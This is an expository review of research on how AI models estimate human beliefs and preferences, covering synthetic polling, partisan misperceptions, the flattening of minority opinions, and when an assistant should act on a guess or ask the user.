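These models date from 2024, but later ones show the same tendency. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports a test with a guessing game. In the usual version, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects random guesses, averaging 50, should pick 33. Someone who expects everyone else to pick 33 should pick 22, and perfectly logical players would all end up at 0. Real people stop after a step or two of this reasoning,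 so a player who expects perfect logic loses. The models tended to lose this way against both first-year students and experienced scientists. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick among them.

In late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5's predictions of how Park and colleagues' participants would play games for money still erred towards the most profitable choices. One possible reason is that models tend to make such choices themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximize expected gains unless instructed otherwise. An assistant with this tendency might assume that a user will happily change trains twice to save $15.

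### Do models know what people get wrong about climate action?

Powdthavee and Geiger tested four models on the global survey in which people underestimated each other's willingness to pay for climate action. They asked the models what people in each of the survey's 125 countries had guessed about their compatriots. The fullest prompt included the country's wealth, climate and population, and the percentage of people there who were willing to pay. For Argentina, they gave the models the true figure of 62.2 percent and asked what Argentines had guessed on average.

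| Source | Average gap between true willingness and people's guess | Average error in estimating people's guess | Average error with only the country's name | Weight on people's own willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 28.7 points | | | 0.79 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.3 points | 4.6 points | 7.6 points | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.0 points | 7.0 points | 8.1 points | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.4 points | 13.2 points | 9.0 points | 0.96 |
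| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.2 points | 14.8 points | 13.0 points | 0.95 |

The weights show how closely people's guesses track actual willingness across countries. In the survey, if willingness in one country was one standard deviation higher than in a similar country, the average guess was 0.79 standard deviations higher. Claude reproduced that relationship almost exactly and predicted people's guesses about as well as statistical models that Powdthavee and Geiger fitted to other countries' survey data.

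GPT-4o mini and Gemini gave the true figure too much weight. GPT-4o mini's average error rose to 13.8 points when the researchers told it how many people were willing, rather than only the country's name. It apparently treated the information in its prompt as public knowledge. Its average error was about the same size as its underestimate of the gap, so nearly all of its errors were in this direction.

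This could mislead an assistant that is helping to write a climate appeal. Suppose 69 percent of a town's residents would contribute. An assistant that assumes a 15-point gap would expect residents to guess 54 percent, and would conclude that they already know most of the town would contribute. It might then leave out the 69 percent figure, which would surprise them.

The results for Claude and Llama are encouraging but limited. The survey was public before the test, so the models may have been trained on some of it, although Gemini, which had the most recent training data, did worst. All four models were less accurate for poorer countries and those with less internet access. On support for 24 American climate policies, Llama's average error was 3.7 points, Claude's was 8.3 and GPT-4o mini's was 17.0, while Gemini produced no predictions.

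Even a perfect score would show only that a model can identify the misperception, not that it avoids the same mistake. A model that repeated the mistake would answer 43 percent when asked what share of people are willing to contribute. Powdthavee and Geiger never asked the models that question, and their most detailed prompt included the answer.

### What do models think partisans believe?

American partisans hold some of the best-documented misperceptions of each other. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025), Democrats and Republicans guessed how much a typical member of the other party supported political violence and undemocratic practices. On average, they overestimated this support on every question.

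Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, compared people's and models' beliefs about the parties directly. They used ten questions from a long-running American election survey, on topics such as health insurance and defence spending. Respondents had placed themselves on a scale, usually from 1 to 7, and had also placed the two parties. Six models then placed the parties on the same scales. If *R* is the average position of Republican respondents and *D* that of Democrats, the exaggeration γ satisfies

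predicted Republican position = *R* + γ(*R* − *D*).

Suppose Democrats average 3.5 and Republicans 4.5. A γ of 0 would put Republicans at 4.5, which is correct, and a γ of 1 would put them at 5.5, one point too far from the Democrats.

| Who placed the parties | Average exaggeration γ | Divided by people's |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.76 | 1.7 |
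| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 3.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 3.8 |

All six models therefore amplified people's error on average. But γ varied so much between questions that the smaller differences may be due to chance, and the models are now old. The question was also about "the Democratic Party", which could mean its politicians as well as its voters. If politicians hold stronger views than voters, some of the apparent exaggeration is correct. This ambiguity affects people's answers too, but models' answers may reflect party platforms more.

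Jeoung and colleagues also tried explaining the bias to the models before asking for predictions. This reduced GPT-4's score on their measure of stereotyping from 115 to 27, whereas a similar warning had hardly changed how much Krueger and Clement's students projected. The explanation barely affected Qwen's score and raised Llama 3's. A lower score isn't always better, because Llama 3's had started below the level in the real survey data. To tell whether the explanation helps, researchers would need to check whether the predicted positions moved closer to the true ones.

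Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, tested whether models can play partisans who misjudge the other side. They compared the simulated partisans with real ones in three earlier studies, each of which measured a different gap:

- **Hostility:** the difference between how a party's members rate their own party on traits such as honesty and intelligence and how their opponents rate it.
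- **Subversion:** the difference between how willing a party's members think their own side is to undermine democracy and how willing their opponents think it is.
- **Meta-perception:** the difference between how one party rates people and how the other party thinks it rates them.

Some simulated partisans had only a list of demographic facts, including their party. Others had a long life story in the form of an interview, which another model had made up. These are some of the results for Republicans:

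| Who answered | Hostility | Subversion | Meta-perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.61 | 0.40 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, demographic facts | 0.23 | 0.14 | −0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, life story | 1.02 | 0.16 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, demographic facts | 0.09 | 0.13 | 4.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, life story | 0.94 | 0.27 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o, life story and notes by simulated experts | 1.49 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

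With only demographic facts, Llama reversed the third gap, so its simulated partisans expected their opponents to rate people more kindly than they did. Qwen made the same gap almost four times too large. Giving the models life stories brought most results closer to people's, though the first two gaps usually stayed too small. GPT-4o came close to the human results on those two gaps, but its simulated partisans agreed with one another far more than real partisans do.

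Like the climate test, this test measures how well models reproduce a misperception. A model that convincingly plays a Republican who is suspicious of Democrats may still be able to predict Democrats' actual views accurately. Both abilities matter when an assistant helps a user write to a neighbour from the other party, because the neighbour may expect more hostility than the user feels.

### Are models ever more accurate than people?

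Models seem most likely to correct people's errors about everyday manners. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate various behaviours are in various places, such as laughing at a job interview or singing on a bus. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 percent of participants, GPT-5 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0 percent.

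The participants, however, rated each behaviour themselves, while the models estimated the average rating. Someone who personally hates whistling gives it a low rating even if she knows most people don't mind, so her distaste counts as an error in this comparison. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared norm, which is plausible for shouting in church but less so for bringing a dog to the park. The result shows that models know these norms well. To show that models correct people's misperceptions, the researchers would have had to ask participants to guess the average too.

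The models also made systematic errors, which tended to be similar across models. On a scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while people rated it at 6.4. It rated kissing at the cinema at 7.4, compared with people's 4.6. These errors might come from how people write about such places, since stories contain many strict congregations and many couples kissing at the cinema, but the study didn't test this.

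Nguyen and colleagues asked both people and models for their own view and the majority's. The score combined how often a person or model agreed with the majority and how often they correctly identified the majority view. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral 8x22B, outscored 64.5 percent of people. People had some advantage because their own answers defined the majority, but the result remained after the researchers corrected for this. Because the score mixes a model's opinions with its predictions, it doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from misjudging others.

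In another direct comparison, models did much worse than people. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether people and models infer nonexistent links between groups and behaviour. In one task, an unbiased respondent would choose the smaller of two communities half the time. People chose it 46 percent of the time, while the models chose it 31 points less often on average. Since people showed almost no error, something other than imitation probably caused most of the models' error.

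### Copying what people do

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that models may absorb people's errors from text even when the text identifies them as errors. They had GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 accept or reject coin-flip bets, then calculated how much more each model weighed losses than gains. When it had read nothing, GPT-4o gave losses 1.09 times the weight of equal gains. After it read the abstract of a paper reporting that people give losses almost twice as much weight, the figure rose to 1.79, although the paper describes this tendency as a bias. After it read an abstract reporting almost no such tendency, the figure was 1.04. Qwen changed in the same direction, but much less.

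Some of this effect may come from the prompt's instruction to answer using only the information provided. GPT-4o could have taken that to mean it should bet as the people in the paper did.

Another of Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments is harder to explain away. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people had preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, along with three similar choices. Anyone would take the larger sum, so these choices show no preference for Tenits. Yet GPT-4o concluded every time that people preferred Tenits, and both models then favoured Tenits in their own choices. They did so less often when choosing Tenits would have halved their expected winnings.

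The models also ignored how much evidence they had. In a third experiment, a report on how people bet had about the same effect whether it described 43 people or 10,583. If a user once chose a sushi platter for twelve over a curry for ten because twelve people were coming, an assistant that reasons like this could wrongly conclude from her order history that she prefers sushi.

### Private dissent among AI agents

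Groups of AI agents can also develop their own pluralistic ignorance. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) put 20 agents into each of 100 discussions about a rule or custom. In one, a homeowners' association considers phasing out petrol leaf blowers, and its president has publicly praised the plan. The prompts gave 16 of the agents a private objection and the other four genuine support. Across eight models, between 64 and 94 percent of the private objectors voiced no opposition.

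YS then asked objectors from three of the models to estimate privately what percentage of the group opposed the rule. GPT-4o mini's agents estimated 66 percent on average, GPT-4o's 49 and Kimi-K2.7's 42. The correct figure was 80, so they underestimated dissent by 14 to 38 points. The Kimi average may be wrong, because the paper also reports that only 0.1 percent of Kimi's agents put opposition below half, which is impossible with an average of 42.

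The standard prompt told objectors that most others seemed to support the rule and that they should try to fit in. Without these instructions, between 52 and 92 percent still failed to object, so the silence didn't depend on them. The low estimates may have depended on the instructions, since YS doesn't report asking for estimates again without them.

Anyone who takes a polite discussion at face value will underestimate dissent. People make this mistake even when they are hiding an objection themselves and could infer that others might be doing the same. An AI assistant that reads a team's emails about a new rota could make it too, and report that everyone is happy with the rota.

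Revealing the true level of opposition did little to make agents voice it. When one agent announced that an anonymous poll had found 80 percent opposed, open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in only 25 percent of GPT-4o's discussions and in none of Kimi's. When the agent said more vaguely that several people shared its concerns, open opposition rose that much in 64 percent of GPT-4o's discussions.

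No human groups took part in these discussions, so the results can't show whether the agents conform more than people do. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared AI and human groups on a logic puzzle. Each AI group started from the answers that members of a real group had given before their discussion. In the two closest comparisons, the AI groups reached consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had. This is a reason to distrust agreement among simulated colleagues, although a puzzle, unlike a choice of restaurant, has a right answer.

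### Inherited, amplified or corrected?

| What the model has to judge | Result so far | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What a person's choices reveal | Inherited: models interpret choices much as people do | Nobody knows the choosers' real preferences |
| How rationally people gamble | Same direction as people's error, size unknown | No human predictions of the same gambles |
| Where American parties stand | Amplified | Old models, and a question about parties rather than voters |
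| Whether a group and a behaviour are linked | Amplified | People made almost no error |
| What people consider appropriate | Possibly corrected | People gave their own ratings, not guesses |
| Which opinion most people hold | Most models scored below the median person | The score mixes opinions with predictions |
| How many people would pay for climate action | Not yet tested | Researchers asked only what people believe about others |
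| What the other party's members want | Not yet tested | Models played partisans instead of giving their own estimates |
| How many members of a group privately disagree | Not yet tested against people | Only AI agents took part |

Of these studies, only Jeoung and colleagues' test of party positions and Nguyen and colleagues' test of common opinions compare models' estimates of real people's views with both the truth and human estimates. Only Jeoung and colleagues' test measures the size and direction of the errors. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* makes a similar comparison, but for groups in an experimental task. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues for treating people and models alike in such tests, since both have to estimate a group's average judgment without being able to observe it.

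A third such study would be easy, because the climate survey already contains both the true share of people in each country who would contribute 1 percent of their income and people's guesses of that share. Researchers would only have to ask each model for its own guess, without giving it the survey's figures.

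## How well do AI models estimate what groups of people want?

An assistant often needs to estimate what a group of people wants when it can't ask them. If a shop owner wonders whether to stop taking cash, her assistant has to guess how her customers would react. A council's assistant might have to guess what the residents of a street want, and a manager's assistant might have to guess what a department wants. Survey researchers have tested models on a very similar task, because a model that could answer polls in people's place would save a lot of money. They can check the models' answers against what real people said.

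### Polls without people

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, built digital twins of people on its own survey panel. Pew gave each twin the panellist's demographic profile and earlier answers (Wang, Shan and Ku, *Necessary for What?*, 2026).

The twins' errors about individuals didn't cancel out in the totals. The synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, also reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

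Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome, has measured such errors in several tests. FlowingData reports that in Verasight's 2025 test, models missed the true figures for Donald Trump's approval and for voting intentions by between 4 and 23 percentage points, depending on the model. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump, and it almost never answered "don't know", which about 3 percent of people did. The error averaged about 8 points for the main demographic groups and reached 15 points for disapproval of Trump among Black respondents. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, errors could reach 30 points for the smallest groups.

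Models do much better on questions that pollsters ask all the time. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes the company's attempt to build the strongest synthetic poll it could. The poll was off by about 2 points on much-polled questions, but by up to 12.8 points on others. This is probably because a model has read many polls on topics like presidential approval and can more or less repeat them. Nobody has polled the shop owner's customers about cash, so her assistant's task is closer to predicting answers to the less-polled questions.

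Predicting an election tests a model on a result that can't have been in its training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic polls for 14 Senate races in November 2026 missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points. Averages of real polls taken the same day were more accurate but still imprecise, missing by 6.4 points. (Both figures are the square root of the average squared error.)

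### How a minority disappears

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) asked GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models to answer questions about abortion and unauthorized immigration as Americans of various backgrounds. The models severely under-represented minority opinions within each group.

They suggest that models do this because it pays. Suppose a model knows that 70 percent of a group hold one view and 30 percent hold the other, and nothing else about the person it has to imitate. If it gives the majority view with probability *q*, it matches the person with probability

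0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*.

If 70 percent of a group holds one view and 30 percent holds the other, a model that gives the two views in those proportions will match a randomly chosen member 58 percent of the time, while a model that always gives the majority view will match 70 percent of the time. Rewarding a model for matching individuals therefore also rewards it for leaving out the minority.

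This is probably only part of the explanation. In the first stage of training, developers score a language model on the probability it gives to the text that actually follows, so it scores best by reporting 70 and 30. The argument fits later training better, when developers reward a model for giving one good answer.

The missing minority can change a decision even when the model is right about the majority. At the firm with the late dinners, 70 of the 100 employees want to finish by nine and 30 want to stay. Suppose the firm can also reserve a bar next door for anyone who wants to carry on, which is worth the cost if at least 15 people go. An assistant that simulates the staff might come to any of these conclusions:

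| Estimate | Want to stay late | When dinner ends | Does it reserve the bar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real split | 30 | Nine | Yes |
| A partly flattened split | 10 | Nine | No |
| The majority answer for everyone | 0 | Nine | No |

All three assistants choose the right time for dinner, so they would all get full marks on a test of whether they identified the majority's preference, but only the first does anything for the other 30 people.

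### Too different or too alike

Flattening opinion within groups can also distort the differences between them, in either direction. Suppose half of a firm's staff have young children, and a model gives everyone in each half that half's majority answer:

| Share who want an early end | With young children | Without | Whole firm | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm, real | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
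| First firm, simulated | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
| Second firm, real | 80% | 60% | 70% | 20 points |
| Second firm, simulated | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The same tendency makes the estimated gap between the two groups five times too large in the first firm and removes it in the other. In the first firm, the overall estimate is exactly right even though the estimates for both groups are off by 40 points. These estimates lack what Li and colleagues call structural consistency, which requires a model to be accurate for broad groups and for the narrower groups within them.

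Real tests have also produced accurate overall averages but inaccurate estimates of how opinions vary between kinds of people. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT play survey respondents and rate how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those in a real American survey, but 48 percent of the statistical links between people's characteristics and their ratings differed from the real ones.

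In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that the main problem with AI models' estimates was that they exaggerated differences between groups. They gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, a person's demographic details and asked how that person would answer questions about social attitudes in the United States and about values in 63 countries. Americans' political leanings explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in their actual confidence in banks, but explained up to about 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers.

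The paper also considers a company that uses these answers to decide which segment of the public to target. The models made the gaps between segments two to four times too large, and the company would have targeted the wrong segment in 50 to 72 percent of cases. On the international questions, the models' answers showed a split that didn't exist among real people in up to 41 percent of cases.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite problem, that models made groups look more alike than they are. They tested 14 models on American surveys about inequality and national identity, using prompts that included each respondent's answers to eight other questions. The models preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. These errors were largest for religious and ethnic groups.

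The eight earlier answers gave these models more to rely on than demographic labels, which might explain why they didn't exaggerate, although Pew's twins exaggerated despite also having earlier answers. The topic also seems to matter. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, and found that the models exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others. The models rarely identified which groups differed most, and different models sometimes distorted the same group's answer to the same question in different ways. An assistant therefore can't correct its estimates with a simple rule such as halving every estimated difference.

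Reproducing a known difference between groups doesn't show that a model understands them. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving models one person's earlier answers with another person's demographic profile. For example, a retired woman's answers might be paired with the profile of a 25-year-old man. The differences between groups in the models' answers depended more on the profiles than on the earlier answers. A model that relies on demographic profiles can reproduce a familiar gap between young and old, but that is little evidence about what either group thinks of a new proposal.

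### People whose job is to know

Elected politicians are a natural comparison because they also have to estimate the wishes of people they mostly haven't met. The political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 American politicians about their constituents' opinions on nine issues. In 2012 and 2014, state-level politicians from both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans overestimated it more. In an early analysis of the 2012 answers, conservative politicians were off by more than 20 percentage points on average, and liberal politicians by several.

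The error also occurs outside the United States. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and most of them overestimated how conservative voters are. In the same four countries, Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues found that politicians were hardly better than ordinary citizens at estimating public opinion, and that they misjudged their own parties' voters too.

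These figures are in the same range as the models' errors for subgroups, but the questions were different, so they don't show whether a model or a politician would do better. Models and politicians also err in different directions at least some of the time. Verasight's best model in 2025 overestimated the public's hostility to a Republican president, while politicians overestimated how conservative voters were.

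Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians may be misled by who contacts them, because Republican citizens were especially likely to get in touch. An assistant that learns about stakeholders from an inbox has the same problem. Suppose 700 of an app's 1,000 users like its new design and 300 dislike it. If 2 percent of those who like it and 10 percent of those who dislike it write in, the company receives 14 favourable messages and 30 complaints. An assistant that counted messages would conclude that about two-thirds of users dislike the design, when in fact 70 percent like it.

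### What makes the estimates better

Simulating more people improves accuracy only a little, because it reduces random error but not bias. Suppose opinion is split about evenly and a model overstates support for a plan by 8 points. With 100 simulated respondents, the typical error is about 9.4 points, because random error adds to the bias. With 10,000, it is still 8.0. A random sample of 40 real people would have a typical error of 7.9 points and no bias, if they all replied.

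Verasight's strongest synthetic poll did not improve when the company simulated more people, used newer models or combined several models. In its *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Verasight tried GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning, added people's voting records and included an extra question about their attitudes, but none of these reliably improved accuracy. Combining models can also make the answers too uniform, a problem that *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) calls "homogeneity-by-averaging".

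Wang and colleagues found that giving AI models people's demographic profiles as well as their earlier answers hardly improved predictions about individuals. It did improve estimates for the whole population, but with most models, much of this gain remained when the profiles came from census data or invented people. The respondents' own profiles were necessary only for comparisons between groups.

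That profile can also identify the person it describes. In the Pew sample, four demographic facts were enough to single out 0.1 percent of people, the eight earlier answers 18 percent, and both together 90 percent. An assistant that passes customers' records to another model for a better estimate may reveal who those customers are.

Real survey data helps most when it replaces the model's guesses. Chen and colleagues compared the models with a lookup table that predicts each person will give the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the most accurate model only matched the table. On the international questions, the models were 11 to 22 points less accurate than the best predictor Chen and colleagues built from survey data. Neither using a more capable model nor asking for probabilities instead of single answers solved the problem.

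Ratto compared the models' estimates for particular groups with an even simpler baseline, which gave every group the average answer of the whole survey. The models were less accurate than the baseline. If a poll finds that 62 percent of a town's residents want to close a street to cars, and an assistant has to guess what residents without degrees want, 62 percent is probably a better starting point than a model's estimate. This result holds across many questions, but there are obvious exceptions. For example, an assistant shouldn't assume that wheelchair users share the average view of a building with no lift.

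Wang and colleagues note that combining a model's predictions with a small set of human answers can restore valid estimates for a population. Suppose a council asks 200 random residents about the street, and 57 percent are in favour. The model predicted 70 percent support among those 200 but 65 percent in the whole town, which suggests that the sample happens to be more supportive than the town as a whole. The council can lower its estimate below 57 percent, by an amount that depends on how well the predictions track real differences between residents.

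If *r* is the correlation between the predictions and people's answers, the best adjustment makes a survey of *n* people about as precise as an ordinary survey of

*n* / (1 − *r*²)

people, as long as the model has made predictions for a much larger population. With a correlation of 0.5, the 200 answers would be worth 267. With a correlation of 0.2, about what Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins, they would be worth 208. The model would have saved the council eight interviews.

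### Using a rough estimate

An assistant should look for a published survey before it guesses. Ideally, the survey asked the same group the same question recently, but an older poll or one from a neighbouring town may still be more accurate than a simulation. If the assistant finds only an overall figure, it should say so rather than invent a breakdown by age or income.

If an AI has to guess, it should report both the disagreement within the group, such as 70 percent in favour and 30 percent against, and its own uncertainty about that split. That uncertainty is wider than the average error. If errors follow a bell curve and average 8 points, a range has to extend about 20 points in each direction to contain the truth 95 percent of the time. An assistant that guesses that 70 of the 100 employees want an early end should therefore allow for anything from 50 to 90. Between 10 and 50 people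 would then want to stay late, so reserving the bar is a reasonable choice over most of the range, which the summary "staff prefer to finish by nine" would have hidden.

The range should be wider for groups that models estimate less accurately. With an average error of 15 points, it would have to extend about 37 points in each direction, which rules out very little. Across all the questions Ratto examined, models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. These people may also be the least likely to answer a customer survey or write to the council, so an assistant can't assume that its other sources make up for the model's errors. Surveys of real people are also less accurate for small groups. If only 20 of a poll's respondents belong to a group that is evenly split, chance alone produces a typical error of about 11 points.

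These statistics are of limited use for a small team. Even a perfect figure for office workers in general wouldn't show whether a particular person on a team of six eats fish.

### Is a poor estimate better than none?

One could object that this standard is too strict. If an assistant ignores stakeholders because it can't estimate their wishes accurately, the decision will follow the wishes of the user, who may never have thought about the stakeholders. The politicians' record suggests that people who do think about what others want can also be badly wrong about it.

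This is a good argument for mentioning stakeholders, but an AI can often do that without estimating how many there are. The shop owner's assistant can point out that some customers may have no bank card and that others use cash to keep to a budget. To do so, it only needs to know that such customers probably exist. Estimating a percentage requires much more knowledge, and the evidence on subgroups suggests that models often lack it.

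Whether the percentage helps also depends on what it replaces. A rough figure with a realistic range may be an improvement if the shop owner would otherwise have relied on her own taste. But a simulated survey is likely to be worse than a real one, and it may look convincing enough for the council to cancel the survey it would otherwise have run. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* warns that simulated publics will "fail confidently and persuasively".

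The article also argues that accuracy isn't enough for public decisions, whose legitimacy often comes from giving a voice to the people they affect most. Similarly, Pew Research Center expects that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but considers asking real people a core purpose of polling. Annoni raised much the same objection to predicting patients' wishes. The objection is stronger here because most residents, unlike an unconscious patient, can still answer. It matters little for a dinner booking, where the staff mainly care about when they get home, but a lot for a decision to close the residents' street.

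## When should an assistant act on its guess, and when should it ask?

A user can nearly always answer her assistant's questions, and Eyal and colleagues found with couples that asking works far better than imagining oneself in the other person's place. But an assistant that asked about everything would be more trouble than doing the job oneself, so it has to act on some guesses. How accurate a guess needs to be depends on what the assistant does with it. Suppose it is 70 percent sure that its user prefers aisle seats. That is enough to list aisle seats first, since a mistake only means a moment's scrolling, but not enough to buy a ticket she can't change.

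### Four possible standards

We could require an assistant to be more accurate than guessing the majority answer for everyone, which would at least show that it uses what it knows about the individual. But in Park and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 passed this test using only demographic facts and still got two answers in five wrong. The test can also fail a predictor that is nearly always right. Nearly everyone in Meier and colleagues' survey had the same wish about life-prolonging measures, so predicting that wish for everyone would be accurate but would only match the majority guess.

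Matching a close relative's accuracy is a sensible standard in a hospital, where a relative would otherwise decide. But when the user can answer for herself, the assistant can ask instead of guessing. If it guessed with only the 68 percent accuracy of surrogates, it would get nearly one booking in three wrong.

The accuracy ceiling is the fairest standard for judging the predictor, because it doesn't count people's own inconsistency against the model. With the life stories, GPT-5.4 came close to the ceiling for the information it had but still failed to match a third of the answers. Knowing how close a model is to the ceiling helps a developer decide whether to keep improving it, but a user whose flight the model is booking still has to deal with its wrong guesses. If the ceiling is low because the assistant lacks information that the user has, the assistant has a reason to ask her.

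Calibration is the most useful of the four for deciding whether to act or ask, even though a calibrated assistant may know very little about its user. The decision requires a probability for the particular guess, whereas a hit rate averages over guesses the assistant should act on and guesses it should check.

### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a right action is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs her *L*, and answering a question costs her *k*. If the assistant asks, her answer leads to the right action with probability *q*, which is below 1 if she sometimes misreports what she wants. Acting on a guess that is right with probability *p* is worth

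*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

and asking first is worth

*q* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *k*.

Acting is better when the first amount exceeds the second, which simplifies to

*p* > *q* − *k*/(1 + *L*).

The difference between a right and a wrong action is 1 + *L*, so the last term is the cost of the question as a share of what is at stake. Here are three cases in which a question costs a tenth of what a right action is worth:

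| Situation | *L* | *q* | Act without asking if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disappointing restaurant | 0.5 | 1 | 93% |
| A ticket she can't change | 9 | 1 | 99% |
| A disappointing restaurant, when her answers are unreliable | 0.5 | 0.85 | 78% |

The threshold is high even when the risk is only a disappointing dinner, because answering the question is so little trouble for her. If she were in a meeting and an interruption counted as a loss of 0.5, the first threshold would fall to 67 percent.

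The 0.85 is how often people in the life-stories study chose the life they really preferred, assuming all their inconsistency was noise. A predictor that knew only the majority's preference would match a person's real preference in about 80 percent of those pairs. That is just above the 78 percent threshold, so on average an assistant would do slightly better by going with the majority than by asking. It would do better still if it went with the majority only where opinion is lopsided and asked where opinion is evenly split.

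This reasoning is easy to abuse, since an assistant that assumed its users didn't know their own minds would hardly ever ask them anything. Few people have practice choosing between life as a pastor and life as a folk musician, so they may misjudge which they would prefer, but someone who says she doesn't eat fish is almost certainly right.

Sometimes asking is impossible, because the user is on a plane or the offer expires in a minute. If doing nothing is worth 0, the assistant should act only when

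*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*),

which is 33 percent for the restaurant and 90 percent for the ticket. This second test also matters when the assistant can ask. With *L* = 9 and *q* = 0.85, the first formula gives a threshold of 84 percent, but acting on an 84 percent guess is worth −0.6, and so is asking once and following the answer. The assistant should leave the ticket unbought until it is more than 90 percent sure, perhaps after helping her think the choice through.

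An answer may also be useful more than once. If the user's answer about fish will settle ten dinners, the burden of asking is 0.01 per dinner, and the confidence threshold for guessing rises from 93 to above 99 percent. It makes sense to ask about lasting preferences early and to guess about passing ones. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models a related choice, in which an assistant asks about some of a user's preferences and guesses the rest. The user's benefit depends on how many questions she answers and how close the result comes to what she wants.

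When the guess concerns a colleague, the assistant has to decide whom to ask. Suppose the user can predict her colleague's choice 68 percent of the time, like a surrogate, and asking her subtracts 0.1 from the value of the result. Asking the colleague directly subtracts 0.3 but gives the right answer. With *L* = 0.5, asking the user is worth 0.42 and asking the colleague is worth 0.70. The assistant should therefore ask the colleague, unless it is more than 80 percent sure of its own guess.

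### When the user can correct a mistake

A wrong action costs much less if the user can put it right. Suppose a correction costs her *c* and then gives her what she wanted. A wrong guess is now worth 1 − *c* instead of −*L*, and with *q* = 1 the threshold becomes

*p* > 1 − *k*/*c*.

If correcting a wrong guess is three times as much trouble for the user as answering a question, the assistant should act when it is more than 67 percent sure. If a correction is no more trouble than answering a question, the assistant should always act without asking first. This is why it is usually fine for an assistant to draft an email on a guess but not to send it.

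In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that makes this comparison. It lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates her answer to a possible question and estimates how well it could serve her with that answer. It asks only if that value, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting now.

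In tests on household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone who hasn't said they prefer non-dairy milk, the method satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' undisclosed preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, the assistant asked less when users could correct its answers afterwards. Language models played the users in both tests, and real people may be less patient and less clear.

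### Do models know how sure they are?

The threshold is useful only if the assistant's *p* is roughly right. Imagine three assistants that each guess correctly in 80 of 100 restaurant bookings, with *L* = 0.5, *k* = 0.1 and *q* = 1. Each of them asks whenever its confidence is below 93 percent:

| Assistant's confidence | Questions asked | Total value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 100 | 90 |
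| 98% for half of the bookings and 62% for the rest, both correct | 50 | 93.5 |
| 95% every time | 0 | 70 |

The first two assistants are calibrated, and the second is better because it can tell its good guesses from its bad ones. The third guesses right just as often but never asks, so it is much worse than an assistant that always asks.

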